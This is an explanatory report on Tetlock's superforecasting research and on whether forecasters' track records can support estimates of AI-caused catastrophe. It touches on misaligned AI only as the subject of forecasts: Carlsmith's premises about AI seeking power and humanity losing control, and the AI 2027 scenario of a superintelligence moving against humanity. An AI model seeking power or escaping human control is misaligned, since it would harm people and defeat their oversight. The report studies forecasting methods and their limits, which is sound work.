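# Superforecasting as evidence for AI-risk estimates: the dispute over how far its findings reach

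## What superforecasting is and what it was tested on

Superforecasting is assigning numerical probabilities to future events, mostly political and economic ones, with noticeably better accuracy than most people who try. The term comes from the research of psychologist Philip Tetlock, who has run forecasting tournaments since the 1980s. In a tournament, many people give probabilities for the same events and receive a score once the outcomes are known. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) calls this a level playing field, on which individuals, teams and algorithms compete on accuracy. A superforecaster is someone who ranked in roughly the top two percent of Tetlock's tournaments, or who later received the title on similar grounds from Good Judgment, the company that grew out of them.

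People who estimate the chance of a catastrophe caused by artificial intelligence (AI) often cite Tetlock's research on superforecasting as a reason to take such estimates seriously. Their estimates cover decades, and nobody may ever be able to score them. Critics say the research doesn't support forecasts that far ahead. Whether they are right depends first on what Tetlock tested, on whom, and over what period.

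### Expert Political Judgment

Tetlock began studying expert predictions in 1984, just after getting tenure at Berkeley. He recalled in *Fireside Chat with Philip Tetlock*, a public conversation with Nathan Labenz, that American liberals then feared Ronald Reagan would drive the Soviet Union into a harder line, while conservatives thought the Soviet system would never change. Neither side predicted Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms, but both had an explanation afterwards. Tetlock decided to record experts' predictions in advance and check them later. He started with specialists on the Soviet Union, widened the project over the years, and published the results in 2005 as the book *Expert Political Judgment*.

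Some 280 people, including economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists, made about 28,000 predictions, according to Dan Gardner and Tetlock's *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (Cato Unbound, 2011). The Journal of Accountancy gives a figure of 82,361, almost three times as many, probably because it counts every answer option. Participants rated three possible outcomes of each event from 0 to 10, according to Jason Collins's summary of the book *Expert Political Judgment*. A question might ask whether a country's growth would be below 1.75 percent, above 3.25 percent or in between. The fixed options let Tetlock compare participants with a random guesser, his much-quoted "dart-throwing chimpanzee", which gets a three-way question right a third of the time.

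He asked for forecasts covering 1 to 25 years. Luke Muehlhauser noted in a review for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy that by 2005 only a few of the ten-year forecasts and none of the 25-year ones had reached their end dates. The accuracy figures in the book therefore come mostly from forecasts of one to five years.

The average expert did slightly better than random guessing and slightly worse than a rule that always predicts more of the same. When experts said they were 85 percent sure, they were right about 65 to 70 percent of the time. Ideology, qualifications and access to secrets made no difference to accuracy, but style of thinking did. Experts who fitted everything to one big idea, and who liked the words "certain" and "impossible", did worse than random guessing. Those who drew on many sources and often said "maybe" did modestly better than random guessing. Tetlock called the first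 group hedgehogs and the second foxes, after an essay by the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, and found that formal statistical models beat both.

In these results, experts struggled to beat both well-informed people from other fields and simple extrapolation, which is much harder to beat than chance. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) reject the harsher reading in the Journal of Accountancy, which told its readers that the experts were no more accurate than dart-throwing monkeys.

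### The Good Judgment Project

In 2011 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, opened a tournament to find better ways of collecting and combining such judgments. It ran until 2015 with five university teams, according to *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019). IARPA wanted the teams to beat the plain average of a crowd's forecasts by 20 percent in the first year, rising to 50 percent in the fourth. The Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock ran with the psychologist Barbara Mellers, passed the fourth-year target in the first year, according to a class transcript that Edge (2015) published.

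The forecasters were volunteers. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the 2,246 who started the first year. All had at least a bachelor's degree, most were American men, and their average age was 36. Each took about two hours of psychological and political tests before forecasting. They received $150 for the year regardless of accuracy, and those who did well also earned a place on a leaderboard. Over four years, thousands of volunteers made more than a million forecasts on over 500 events.

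*Confidence Calibration in a Multi-Year Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, by Moore, Swift and colleagues, lists the questions with their opening and closing dates. On 8 November 2011, forecasters got the question "Will Bashar al-Assad remain President of Syria through 31 January 2012?", twelve weeks before the deadline. In June 2012, when a possible Greek exit from the euro was in the news, they were asked whether any country would announce that it intended to leave the Eurozone before April 2013, a little over nine months away. A question on whether the yield on Spain's ten-year bonds would reach 7 percent before September 2012 opened on 16 July and closed on 18 July.

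In the project's first two years, questions stayed open for an average of 102 days, ranging from 2 to 418. Open Philanthropy found that most of the project's forecasts looked one to six months ahead. Tetlock told Labenz that the longest forecasts ran 18 to 24 months and that most ran 12 months or less.

IARPA also tried to avoid questions with obvious answers. Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) reports in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* that a superforecaster told him the organisers picked questions for which a reasonable answer lay between 10 and 90 percent. They cannot have kept to this strictly, since the list includes a question on whether Iran would detonate a nuclear device before the end of 2012.

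Each of these questions had to be resolvable, meaning worded so that by a set date anyone could tell whether the answer was yes or no. Tetlock and colleagues use a "clairvoyance test" for this, which a question passes if a clairvoyant could answer it without asking what the words mean. Old forecasts often fail this test. For example, Open Philanthropy quotes a 1964 prediction that "reliable" weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988. Nobody can mark it right or wrong without first deciding how accurate a forecast must be to count as "reliable".

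Even carefully worded forecasting questions can resolve in unexpected ways. In September 2011 IARPA asked whether a lethal confrontation involving government forces would take place in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. The project's best forecasters started at about 20 percent, the rate of such clashes in past four-month periods, and lowered their estimates as the weeks passed. In December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death with a piece of broken glass, and the question resolved as yes. When IARPA asked again in January, it specified a "significant" lethal confrontation and marked the word with an asterisk.

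### Scoring a forecast

A forecaster's accuracy depends on two separate abilities, calibration and discrimination. Forecasters are well calibrated if the events they call 70 percent likely happen 70 percent of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. Suppose that 20 out of 100 events happen. A forecaster who says 20 percent every time has perfect calibration but no discrimination. A second forecaster says 80 percent for 20 of the events, of which 16 happen, and 5 percent for the other 80, of which 4 happen. The second forecaster is just as well calibrated, and these forecasts also show which events to prepare for.

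The Brier score combines both abilities in one number. It is the squared gap between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not), averaged over all questions, and lower is better. A 90 percent forecast scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if the event happens and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it does not. Answering 50 percent to everything scores 0.25. In the example of the 100 events, the constant 20 percent scores 0.16 and the colleague scores 0.07, and all of the improvement comes from discrimination. Exaggerating makes a forecaster's expected score worse. Someone who believes the probability is 70 percent can expect a score of 0.21 by saying so and 0.25 by saying 90 percent.

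Papers from the Good Judgment Project use an older version of the Brier score, which adds the squared gaps between forecast and outcome for both "yes" and "no". The worst possible score on that scale is 2, and a 90 percent forecast scores 0.02 if the event happens and 1.62 if it doesn't.

The log score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. A 90 percent forecast scores 0.11 if the event happens and 2.30 if it does not. The log score differs most from the Brier score near 0 and 100 percent. If a 99.9 percent forecast is wrong, its Brier score is just under 1, not much worse than the 0.81 for a failed 90 percent forecast, but its log score is 6.91, three times as high. If a forecaster gives zero probability to something that then happens, the log score is infinite. Tetlock and colleagues therefore recommend log scoring for tail risks, possible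 events with a very low probability and very large consequences. IARPA used the Brier score, though Mellers and Ungar's team checked that their main results also held under the log score.

### What selection, training, teaming and aggregation added

Mellers and colleagues randomly assigned the project's volunteers to receive training or none, and to work alone or in a team, so differences between those groups are evidence about the effects of training and teamwork.

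The training took about 45 minutes and taught people to look up how often similar things had happened, average several estimates, and watch for overconfidence. Its benefit lasted through a season of eight to ten months, and Tetlock and colleagues put the gain at 8 to 12 percent. Teams, whose members swapped news articles and criticised one another's reasoning online, were on average 23 percent more accurate than individuals, a figure Kokotajlo takes from Tetlock and Gardner's 2015 book *Superforecasting*.

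Selecting the best forecasters improved accuracy more than training did. After the first year, the researchers took the 60 best performers, five from each experimental condition, and put them in five elite teams of twelve. On the 0-to-2 Brier scale, where lower is better, these superforecasters scored 0.25 in the first week of a question and 0.07 in the last, compared with 0.40 and 0.16 for ordinary teams with training. Much of their lead came from discrimination, the ability to assign higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. Tetlock and colleagues put the gain from selecting superforecasters at 25 to 40 percent and note that this figure, like the one for training, comes from short-range forecasting.

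The superforecasters' lead lasted longer than luck can explain. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* (2015), by Mellers and others, reports that the top group kept up its accuracy two years in a row, when one would expect it to fall back toward the average. Kokotajlo, citing the 2015 book, says about 70 percent of superforecasters kept their rank from one year to the next, whereas only about 2 percent would have done so by chance.

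The 25 to 40 percent figure is harder to interpret. Members of the elite teams were talented, had skilled teammates and worked hard. Superforecasters made an average of 7.8 predictions per question, compared with 1.6 for ordinary team members. The experiment did not randomly assign people to be superforecasters, so it cannot separate the effects of talent, teammates and effort.

In the last step, aggregation, the project's statisticians averaged the forecasts, giving more weight to recent ones and to people with good records, and then pushed the result away from 50 percent. They did this because forecasters who reach the same number from different evidence know more together than any of them does alone. If five advisers independently say 70 percent, each on different grounds, the true probability is probably higher, and the project's formula turned 70 into roughly 85. In 2019 Mellers and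 colleagues reported that the algorithm beat the simple average of a control group by as much as 60 percent. Tetlock concedes that the algorithm did "occasionally crash and burn", and one expert told Kokotajlo that later data made its success in the tournament look like a fluke.

These percentages have different baselines, so they cannot be added together. Calibration was good overall but worst among forecasts of 100 percent. When forecasters gave that probability in the first fifth of the time a question was open, they were right only about 70 percent of the time.

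### A tournament question beside the AI question

The question about Assad is typical of those IARPA asked. Here it is next to the kind of question people now apply the same methods to.

| | Will Assad remain president through 31 January 2012? | Will AI cause human extinction by 2100? |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon | 12 weeks | More than 70 years |
| Precedent | Many rulers have faced revolts, and some have fallen | None |
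| Base rate | Forecasters can count how often such rulers fall within a few months | No past cases to count |
| Feedback | A score within three months, and many more questions to practise on | None within most forecasters' careers |
| Scoring | Anyone can check the answer on the day | After a "yes" nobody is left to check, and a "no" has to wait until 2100 |

The question's wording also needs work. A clairvoyant who saw humanity die out in a war fought with AI-designed weapons would still have to ask whether that counted as extinction "caused" by AI. Careful definitions could settle what counts.

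The missing base rate is a bigger problem. Forecasters in the tournament learned to start with a reference class, a set of similar past cases, and base their first estimate on how often the event had happened in it. The 20 percent for the South China Sea came from this method. For human extinction, a forecaster has to use a reference class of something else, such as the extinction of other species or the arrival of earlier technologies, and the choice can change the estimate a lot. Nuclear war is the closest subject to human extinction that Tetlock covered in his first project, *Expert Political Judgment*. No country has used a nuclear weapon in combat since 1945, and Tetlock and colleagues put nuclear war in a category of its own because of this base rate of zero. In 1997 Tetlock asked 34 people to forecast it over periods of up to a hundred years, the last of which ends in 2097.

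## How superforecasting is cited in support of AI-risk estimates

Some people who cite superforecasting in support of AI-risk estimates appeal to its method. They argue that because tournaments rewarded people for putting explicit probabilities on uncertain events, anyone worried about AI should do the same. Others argue that superforecasters' estimates of AI risk deserve weight because the forecasters have a good record. Sometimes a writer relies only on prestige, mentioning the superforecaster credential next to a claim about AI and leaving readers to connect the two.

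These inferences need different amounts of evidence. Someone who uses superforecasters' methods only has to show that a rough number is more useful than a word like "plausible". Someone who relies on the superforecasters' own judgment needs their skill to carry over from one kind of question to another, and AI extinction lies well outside the kinds of question and the time horizons on which any forecaster's predictions have been scored and found accurate. Appeals to superforecasting's prestige are the hardest to assess, because the writer never states the argument.

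### Forecasting's place in the AI safety community

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024) identifies AI forecasting as one of four places where the AI-safety community develops its ideas and passes them on. The other three are web forums and career advice, safety research, and prize competitions. The paper describes an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. Its members come from overlapping circles interested in existential risk, in effective altruism (a movement that tries to do as much good as possible) and in longtermism, which puts great moral weight on the distant future. Newcomers then take these ideas into jobs at technology companies, universities and policy organisations.

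According to the summary in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), the study also found that the community relies heavily on trust and reputation. A forecasting record is one source of reputation. The study is ethnographic, and it supports the claim that forecasting is central to the community, but it doesn't show how often people cite Tetlock or whether they do so carefully. Answering those questions requires looking at individual cases.

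### Borrowing the method

In 2021 Joseph Carlsmith, a research analyst at Open Philanthropy, wrote the report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* He split the argument for catastrophe by 2070 into six premises, gave each a probability, and multiplied them. Reviewers then had to do the same. In the *Alignment report reviewer questions*, Open Philanthropy told them it wanted "a loose sense of your epistemic relationship to the claim" and preferred even rough probabilities to words such as "unlikely" or "significant risk".

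This is a modest use of probabilities, and it doesn't depend on anyone being a good forecaster. It also adopts only part of Tetlock's method, which used resolvable questions and scored each forecast. Open Philanthropy described some of the claims in its questionnaire as "imprecisely operationalized". A premise about whether people will have "strong incentives" to build a certain kind of AI would fail the clairvoyance test, so nobody could score the answers even in 2070. Two people can use such numbers to find where they disagree, but not to determine which of them is the better forecaster.

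### Borrowing the people

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two critics of appeals to a forecaster's record, sum up the argument as "you can trust this estimate because of my track record" in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). People who make this argument usually hedge it more, though their hedges often concern something other than how far ahead the forecast looks.

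Open Philanthropy went on to commission superforecasters for Carlsmith's report, under a $231,000 contract with Good Judgment. In announcing it, Open Philanthropy described superforecasters as "people with a strong track record of making accurate predictions". It didn't mention how far ahead those predictions looked. Yet Muehlhauser's review for the same grantmaker had found no good data on whether short-range skill carries over to long-range forecasts, as Michael Dickens points out in *Is it so much to ask?*

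The superforecasters gave these answers in 2023:

| Premise (each assumes the ones above it) | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| By 2070 people can build AI that plans and acts strategically at a high level | 65% | 80% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 90% |
| Making it safe is much harder than making it attractive to use | 40% | 58% |
| Some systems seek power and do great damage | 65% | 25% |
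| This grows until humanity loses control | 40% | 5% |
| The loss of control is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| All six | 5% | 1% |

Carlsmith's probabilities for his six premises multiply to about 5 percent. The superforecasters' probabilities multiply to about 0.2 percent, which is less than their overall estimate of 1 percent. This can happen because a group's typical answers to each premise need not multiply to its typical total. The superforecasters rated the first three premises more likely than Carlsmith did, so their lower product comes from the later premises, which concern what happens after someone builds dangerous AI. Individual answers varied enormously, and one reviewer, listed as both a superforecaster and an AI expert, arrived at 0.000009 percent.

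The group's answers also depended on the question. When told to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most human work) exists by 2070, the superforecasters gave a 6 percent chance of existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by a later date, 2200.

Carlsmith hardly changed his mind. He did not find the superforecasters' written arguments persuasive, and he was unsure how far to defer to their numbers on long-term questions, where their record is "less proven". The funder's announcement omits that caveat. Good Judgment published the individual reviews, so readers can weigh the reasoning without relying on the title of superforecaster.

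Samotsvety (2022), a team of accurate forecasters that formed on the forecasting site INFER, gave a far higher estimate. It put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI (AI with goals its makers did not intend) at 25 percent by 2100, assuming no other catastrophe comes first. Eli Lifland, one of the team's founders, surveyed eleven members, dropped the highest and lowest answers, and took the geometric mean of the remaining odds. Only a few members were superforecasters, but the group had mostly recruited people with very strong records on public forecasting sites. The eleven answers ranged from 3 to 91.5 percent, so forecasters with good records can evidently disagree widely on this question.

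Lifland acknowledged several weaknesses. Some members had joined through social connections, which tilted the group towards effective altruism, so he gave a separate figure of 14 percent for the five who had not been highly engaged in the movement before joining. He also apologised for publishing no reasons. The forecasting record was only part of the case even here. When Lifland ranked whose estimates he would defer to, he put people with good judgment who had spent a great deal of time on AI risk, such as Carlsmith, first, Samotsvety second, superforecasters third, and most surveys of AI experts near the bottom.

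*Samotsvety's AI risk forecasts* contains no warning about the time horizon. A track record compiled by September 2022 could include only questions that had already resolved, while the takeover question runs for another 78 years. A reply in the comments on the Effective Altruism Forum version relied on the same kind of record. A reader had asked why the group's 25 percent was more than ten times the 2 to 2.5 percent on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, and the reply pointed out that Lifland's accuracy there was comparable to that of the whole community combined.

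When another reader doubted that Samotsvety was better than superforecasters, Lifland cited INFER's leaderboard, where he and his two co-founders had outscored every superforecaster. He also recalled that a few weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine, superforecasters had given an 84 percent chance that it would not, while he had given 55 percent. Those are fair points about short-range accuracy, but he was defending a ranking of forecasts for 2100. One of the co-founders, Nuño Sempere, has since written that excellent forecasters are an imperfect fit for long-term questions.

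The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which Tetlock helped to found, has been more careful to state the limits of superforecasters' record. It ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) in 2022, and *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the superforecasters who took part were less worried about AI than subject experts were. When the institute first published the results, in *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, it credited superforecasters with accuracy "over short time horizons". Open Philanthropy's announcement includes no such qualification.

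The most recent version of the argument relies on AI models instead of human forecasters. In *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), FRI introduced the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a dashboard on which four leading AI models forecast disasters. At its launch in September 2026, the median forecast for an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity was 0.47 percent by 2030 and 6 percent by 2050. As a reason to trust these figures, FRI cites a July result in which an AI model matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, FRI's own test. FRI says this gives "some basis" for thinking that AI forecasting may now be state of the art.

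The wording is cautious, and FRI acknowledges that AIRO's forecasts are of a different kind. Still, the argument now has an extra step, because it goes from the superforecasters' record to an AI's record and then to events decades away. The AI that earned the record may also not be the one making the forecast. AIRO uses general models. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten and had earlier published *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, notes that these are about six months behind the best AI forecasters, which are usually specialised systems.

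Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, also thinks AI progress is the one subject on which forecasting techniques "seem to break down". He writes that in the summer of 2026 top forecasters gave AI a 5 percent chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and that it did solve one. He wants researchers to measure how quickly AI forecasters lose accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of question. He adds that it is hard to persuade politicians to take forecasts seriously but easy to persuade effective altruists. If he is right, caveats matter most when the readers are effective altruists.

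### Borrowing the prestige

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a detailed scenario in which AI begins to speed up its own development in 2027 and reaches superintelligence by early 2028. In the scenario, a misaligned superintelligence could move against humanity as early as 2030. The AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario, writes on its *About Us* page that Lifland "ranks first on the RAND Forecasting Initiative all-time leaderboard". Kokotajlo and Lifland repeated this credential when they posted the scenario on the Effective Altruism Forum. Neither biography specifies which questions the leaderboard covers or how far into the future they extend.

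In *Introducing AI 2027* (2025), Alexander, who helped to write the scenario, called Lifland "a superforecaster". The team's own page doesn't use that title, and in 2022 Lifland compared himself and his co-founders with superforecasters as a separate group. The word had become a general term of praise for anyone with an excellent record.

The launch post also cites as a credential *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story about AI that Daniel Kokotajlo, now the project's director, published in 2021. Alexander says that Kokotajlo "got it all right" and then lists exceptions, such as an expected rise in AI propaganda that never came. Unlike any tournament leaderboard, the story provides a record of forecasting AI itself over several years. But it is only one story, nobody scored it as a set of probabilities, and people noticed it because it turned out well. Without knowing how many similar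 stories failed, it's hard to say how much of its accuracy was due to skill.

The team did hedge the scenario. Alexander had "no illusions that we'll get as lucky as last time" and described it as an 80th-percentile fast outcome, with the authors' own medians falling later. On the project's website, the team said that events after April 2027 no longer felt close to a robust prediction. The scenario's horizon is also far shorter than that of forecasts for 2100. But the team cited the forecasting credential without qualification and has continued to do so. By December 2026, the AI Futures Project listed Lifland as second on the RAND leaderboard, on a page that also promotes the team's newer scenario, *AI 2040*.

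Some mentions of the title "superforecaster" are reasonable. Good Judgment's profile *Meet Superforecaster® Malcolm Murray* describes Murray's work on the International AI Safety Report and his policy advice to governments. He scored in the top 2 percent in the third season of Tetlock's tournament, so the title is accurate, and a profile of a forecaster is a natural place for it. Using the title becomes an overreach when someone treats it as support for a particular estimate. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) makes the same complaint about well-known AI experts, arguing that their numbers rest on reputation because there is no data behind them.

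### The same credential against the alarm

People who think the danger is small also cite superforecasters. The XPT's superforecasters gave a median probability of 0.38 percent for AI-caused extinction by 2100, and those who reviewed Carlsmith's report put catastrophe by 2070 at 1 percent. Some readers welcomed the second figure as an outside check on organisations that treat AI as the world's most important problem. Some people alarmed by AI have countered the low figures with Samotsvety's 25 percent. Both sides rely on the forecasters' reputations, and so assume that skill at short-range forecasting carries over to forecasts decades ahead. If it doesn't, those reputations give no special authority to either the low or the high estimates.

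Sceptics also use Tetlock's older findings about experts. *Red teaming existential risk from AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites "Phil Tetlock's work on forecasting" to argue against deferring to AI researchers who warn of disaster. That work gives some reason to doubt experts in general, but Tetlock never tested AI researchers on AI, so it can't show that their estimates are too high.

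The columnist Tim Harford is more guarded. In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) responds to Evan Hubinger of the AI company Anthropic, who had put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at over 10 percent. Harford introduces AIRO as a project involving Tetlock and reports its figures as under 0.5 percent by 2030 and under 5 percent by 2050. The two estimates do conflict, since AIRO's 2050 figure is lower even though it covers a longer period and counts the death of a tenth of humanity, not just extinction. But Harford offers the comparison "for what it's worth" and concedes that Tetlock's approach of setting a deadline and waiting is "not wholly satisfactory" when the prediction is that everyone will die. The low figures also depend on the dates chosen, since AIRO's forecast for 2100 was 12.3 percent at launch.

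## The critics' case that a forecasting record does not carry over to AI extinction

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should disregard both high and low estimates of AI risk. They object to using the numbers to justify public policy, above all restrictions on AI development. They don't mind people forecasting AI extinction as an academic exercise, and they accept that companies may find the results useful.

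Narayanan and Kapoor begin with a sceptic who asks a forecaster to justify a probability. The forecaster can point to similar past cases, a theory of how the event would come about, or personal judgment. For AI extinction, they find no similar cases and no adequate theory, which leaves judgment. They conclude that a good track record can't show that someone's judgment on this subject is reliable.

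### Past cases, theory and judgment

An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of a reference class of similar drivers. No single reference class is correct, but switching between reasonable ones might change the estimate by 20 percent, which insurers can tolerate. Political events leave more room for choice. No country had ever left the euro, but Tetlock has pointed out that a Greek exit could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced currency conversion.

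Narayanan and Kapoor argue that past events are a much poorer guide to AI extinction than to politics, though they grant that the difference is one of degree. In their view, the comparisons people use, from animal extinctions to the industrial revolution, don't help with the two main unknowns, which are whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI and whether people will lose control of it.

A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Astronomers can estimate how often an asteroid might wreck civilisation, though nobody has seen it happen, by extrapolating from thousands of recorded small impacts to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them work out how big an impact would darken the sky for long enough to ruin the world's harvests.

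For AI, the nearest equivalent is a group of models that predict when computers will match the computing power of the human brain. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, reports that estimates of the brain's computing power differ by orders of magnitude. Modest changes to such inputs can move the predicted date by decades. Even a reliable date for human-level AI would not establish how likely people are to lose control of it.

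That leaves subjective probability, a number for how strongly a person expects something, whether or not it is based on data. Narayanan and Kapoor call such probabilities "feelings dressed up as numbers". They read the reasons XPT participants gave and found no quantitative models of what happens once powerful AI exists. One scenario among those reasons was that an AI accidentally wipes out humanity by cooling the planet to make computers run faster.

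The participants' estimates differed by a factor of 100 or more, and published figures still vary widely. In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute contrasted two of them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, had given a 25 percent chance of human extinction within a few decades. Experts had given a 2 percent chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2050, a broader category than extinction.

Forecasters can disagree widely without all of them guessing. Those in Tetlock's tournaments also relied heavily on judgment, and people could tell from the scores whose judgment was good. If scores could also identify good judgment about AI extinction, it would matter less that nobody can derive the probability. Narayanan and Kapoor see three barriers to using scores this way.

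### No similar past events

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI extinction is so unlike anything forecasters have been scored on that there is no evidence of anyone's skill at estimating it. Similarly, if someone with an excellent record of calling elections announced, without giving any evidence, that aliens would land on Earth within a year, nobody would take the prediction more seriously because of that record, since the two subjects are too different.

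The example is a little loaded, because the imaginary forecaster makes an outlandish claim and gives no reasons for it. People who estimate AI risk usually do give reasons, as Carlsmith did with his six premises. But readers can judge those reasons for themselves, and the election record still adds nothing. The example shows that a record can't replace an argument, though not that forecasting skill never carries over from one kind of question to another.

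Sarma and colleagues also doubt that the record carries over. They contrast a short-term question, such as whether an AI will score above 90 percent on a particular benchmark by 2025, with the question of when AI will reach human-level general intelligence. A forecaster who is well calibrated on the first kind of question may be badly calibrated on the second. The warning is reasonable, but they offer no new data for it. They cite the XPT, in which superforecasters and experts still disagreed about AI after months of discussion. That disagreement means at least one group is wrong, but it can't show which one, so it can't show that the superforecasters' skill failed to carry over.

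The RAND review is also not fully independent support. Sarma and colleagues thank Narayanan for feedback, and they disclose that language models did most of the drafting while people directed, checked and revised the text. The review is about the arrival of AGI, and forecasts of that could one day be scored, unlike forecasts of extinction.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a record of successfully predicting AI milestones, such as benchmark results or economic effects, is evidence that a forecaster will go on predicting milestones well. But it is hard to find a milestone that is both clear and important. For example, more than 1,300 Metaculus forecasters together gave a 96 percent chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. The question defines parity by performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor agree with the forecast,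 but think the definition is too watered down to mean much for policy.

### Small probabilities

Another objection is that a good overall record doesn't show that a forecaster estimates tail risks well. Suppose forecaster A puts the chance of AI extinction at 1 percent, forecaster B puts it at one in a million, and A has the better overall record. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this isn't a reason to prefer A's figure, because A may be slightly better on everyday questions and yet overestimate very rare events by a factor of thousands. That error would barely affect an ordinary score.

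Confusing a 1 percent chance of extinction with a one-in-a-million chance would greatly distort policy. With about eight billion people alive, the first amounts to 80 million expected deaths and the second to 8,000. A government that weighs costs against benefits would accept drastic measures in the first case and few in the second.

To show how little a forecasting record reveals, Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, F and G, who both know the true probability of every event they forecast. These probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent. F always states the true probability. G does too, except that G says 1 percent whenever the truth is lower. F is therefore the better forecaster, and Narayanan and Kapoor ask how many questions it would take for F to have a 95 percent chance of getting the better score.

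The critics estimate that detecting a forecaster's systematic overestimation of tail risks would take about a hundred million questions with the log score and about a trillion with the Brier score. They conclude that the error is "simply empirically undetectable".

G's floor, e, is 0.01 here. Only a share e of the questions have true probabilities below the floor, and F and G agree on all the rest. On that share, F's expected log score is better by an amount proportional to e, so F's average lead over all questions is proportional to e². With the Brier score, the average lead is proportional to e³. Luck also makes each forecaster's score vary from question to question, with a variance of about 0.1. Detecting a lead of size d through that noise takes on the order of 1/d² questions, which is 1/e⁴, or a hundred million, for the log score and 1/e⁶, or a trillion, for the Brier score.

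### The same two forecasters on the same questions

These figures depend on Narayanan and Kapoor's assumption that F and G forecast different sets of events, so each forecaster has separate good and bad luck. In a tournament, everyone answers the same questions, so most of the luck cancels out. The recalculation below is this report's own and changes only that assumption.

On shared questions, F and G tie whenever the true probability is 1 percent or more. If the true probability is 0.5 percent, which is below the floor, F's log score is better by 0.005 when the event doesn't happen. When it does happen, F's score is worse by 0.69, because F gave it half the probability that G did. The event happens one time in 200, so F comes out ahead by about 0.0015 on average.

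Over all questions, including the ties, F's average lead works out at e²/4. The variance of the difference between their scores is also about e²/4, or 0.000025, which is thousands of times smaller than 0.1. For a 95 percent chance that F is ahead, the average lead must be 1.645 times its standard error. The number of questions is then

N ≈ 1.645² × (e²/4) ÷ (e²/4)² ≈ 10.8/e² ≈ 108,000.

With the Brier score, the average lead is e³/3 and the variance is about e⁴/3, so N ≈ 8.1/e², or about 81,000. Both this figure and the log-score figure are somewhat too low, because the formula assumes luck follows a bell curve, whereas F's losses are rare and large. Correcting for this raises the log-score figure to about 135,000.

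| Questions needed to tell F from G | Log score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Different questions (Narayanan and Kapoor) | About 100 million | About 1 trillion |
| Same questions | About 100,000 | About 80,000 |
| Of those, questions with a true probability below 1% | About 1,000 | About 800 |

The last row matters most. F and G differ only on questions below 1 percent, so an organiser testing for this error could ask a thousand of those questions and leave out the other 99,000. Their true probabilities average 0.5 percent, so about five of the thousand events would happen, while G's forecasts imply ten, a difference that is hard but possible to detect.

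Larger errors take fewer forecasts to detect. If a forecaster gives 1 percent to each of 300 unrelated events and none happens, the estimates are probably too high, because a true 1 percent chance would produce that result only about 5 percent of the time. A forecaster like A, who says 1 percent when the truth is one in a million, would almost certainly fail this test.

A real test would be messier than the thought experiment. Forecasters don't know the true probabilities, and organisers would need largely independent events, because a single war or pandemic could settle dozens of questions at once. But the thought experiment doesn't show that overestimates of rare events are undetectable.

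Narayanan and Kapoor are right that current track records don't show whether forecasters can tell a probability of 1 percent from one of 0.01 percent. IARPA's tournament had about 500 questions. Even if their true probabilities had been spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent, only about five would have been below 1 percent, which is too few to test this.

A purpose-built test would also not fully answer the critics. Its thousand questions would have to cover events that happen often enough to count, such as coups, bank failures and large earthquakes. A good score would be evidence of skill with small probabilities, but someone would still have to argue that this skill extends to AI extinction. That is the same problem as in the example of the election forecaster and the aliens.

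### The long wait for an answer

The remaining barrier is that many of these forecasts can't be scored until 2100. Narayanan and Kapoor think researchers may be able to get around this with reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting one another's forecasts. They don't think it helps with the lack of similar events or the insensitivity to small probabilities.

The critics' argument here is about scoring, which is a separate question from whether accuracy fades as the horizon lengthens. If accuracy does fade, even a forecaster with a proven record on AI and on rare events would deserve less trust on forecasts for 2100 than on forecasts for next year.

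### What a government owes its citizens

Narayanan and Kapoor also appeal to a principle of liberal democracy, that the state should not restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This argument doesn't depend on whether the forecasts are accurate. Someone who offers odds on the Kentucky Derby needn't explain them, because listeners can ignore them, but people can't opt out of a law.

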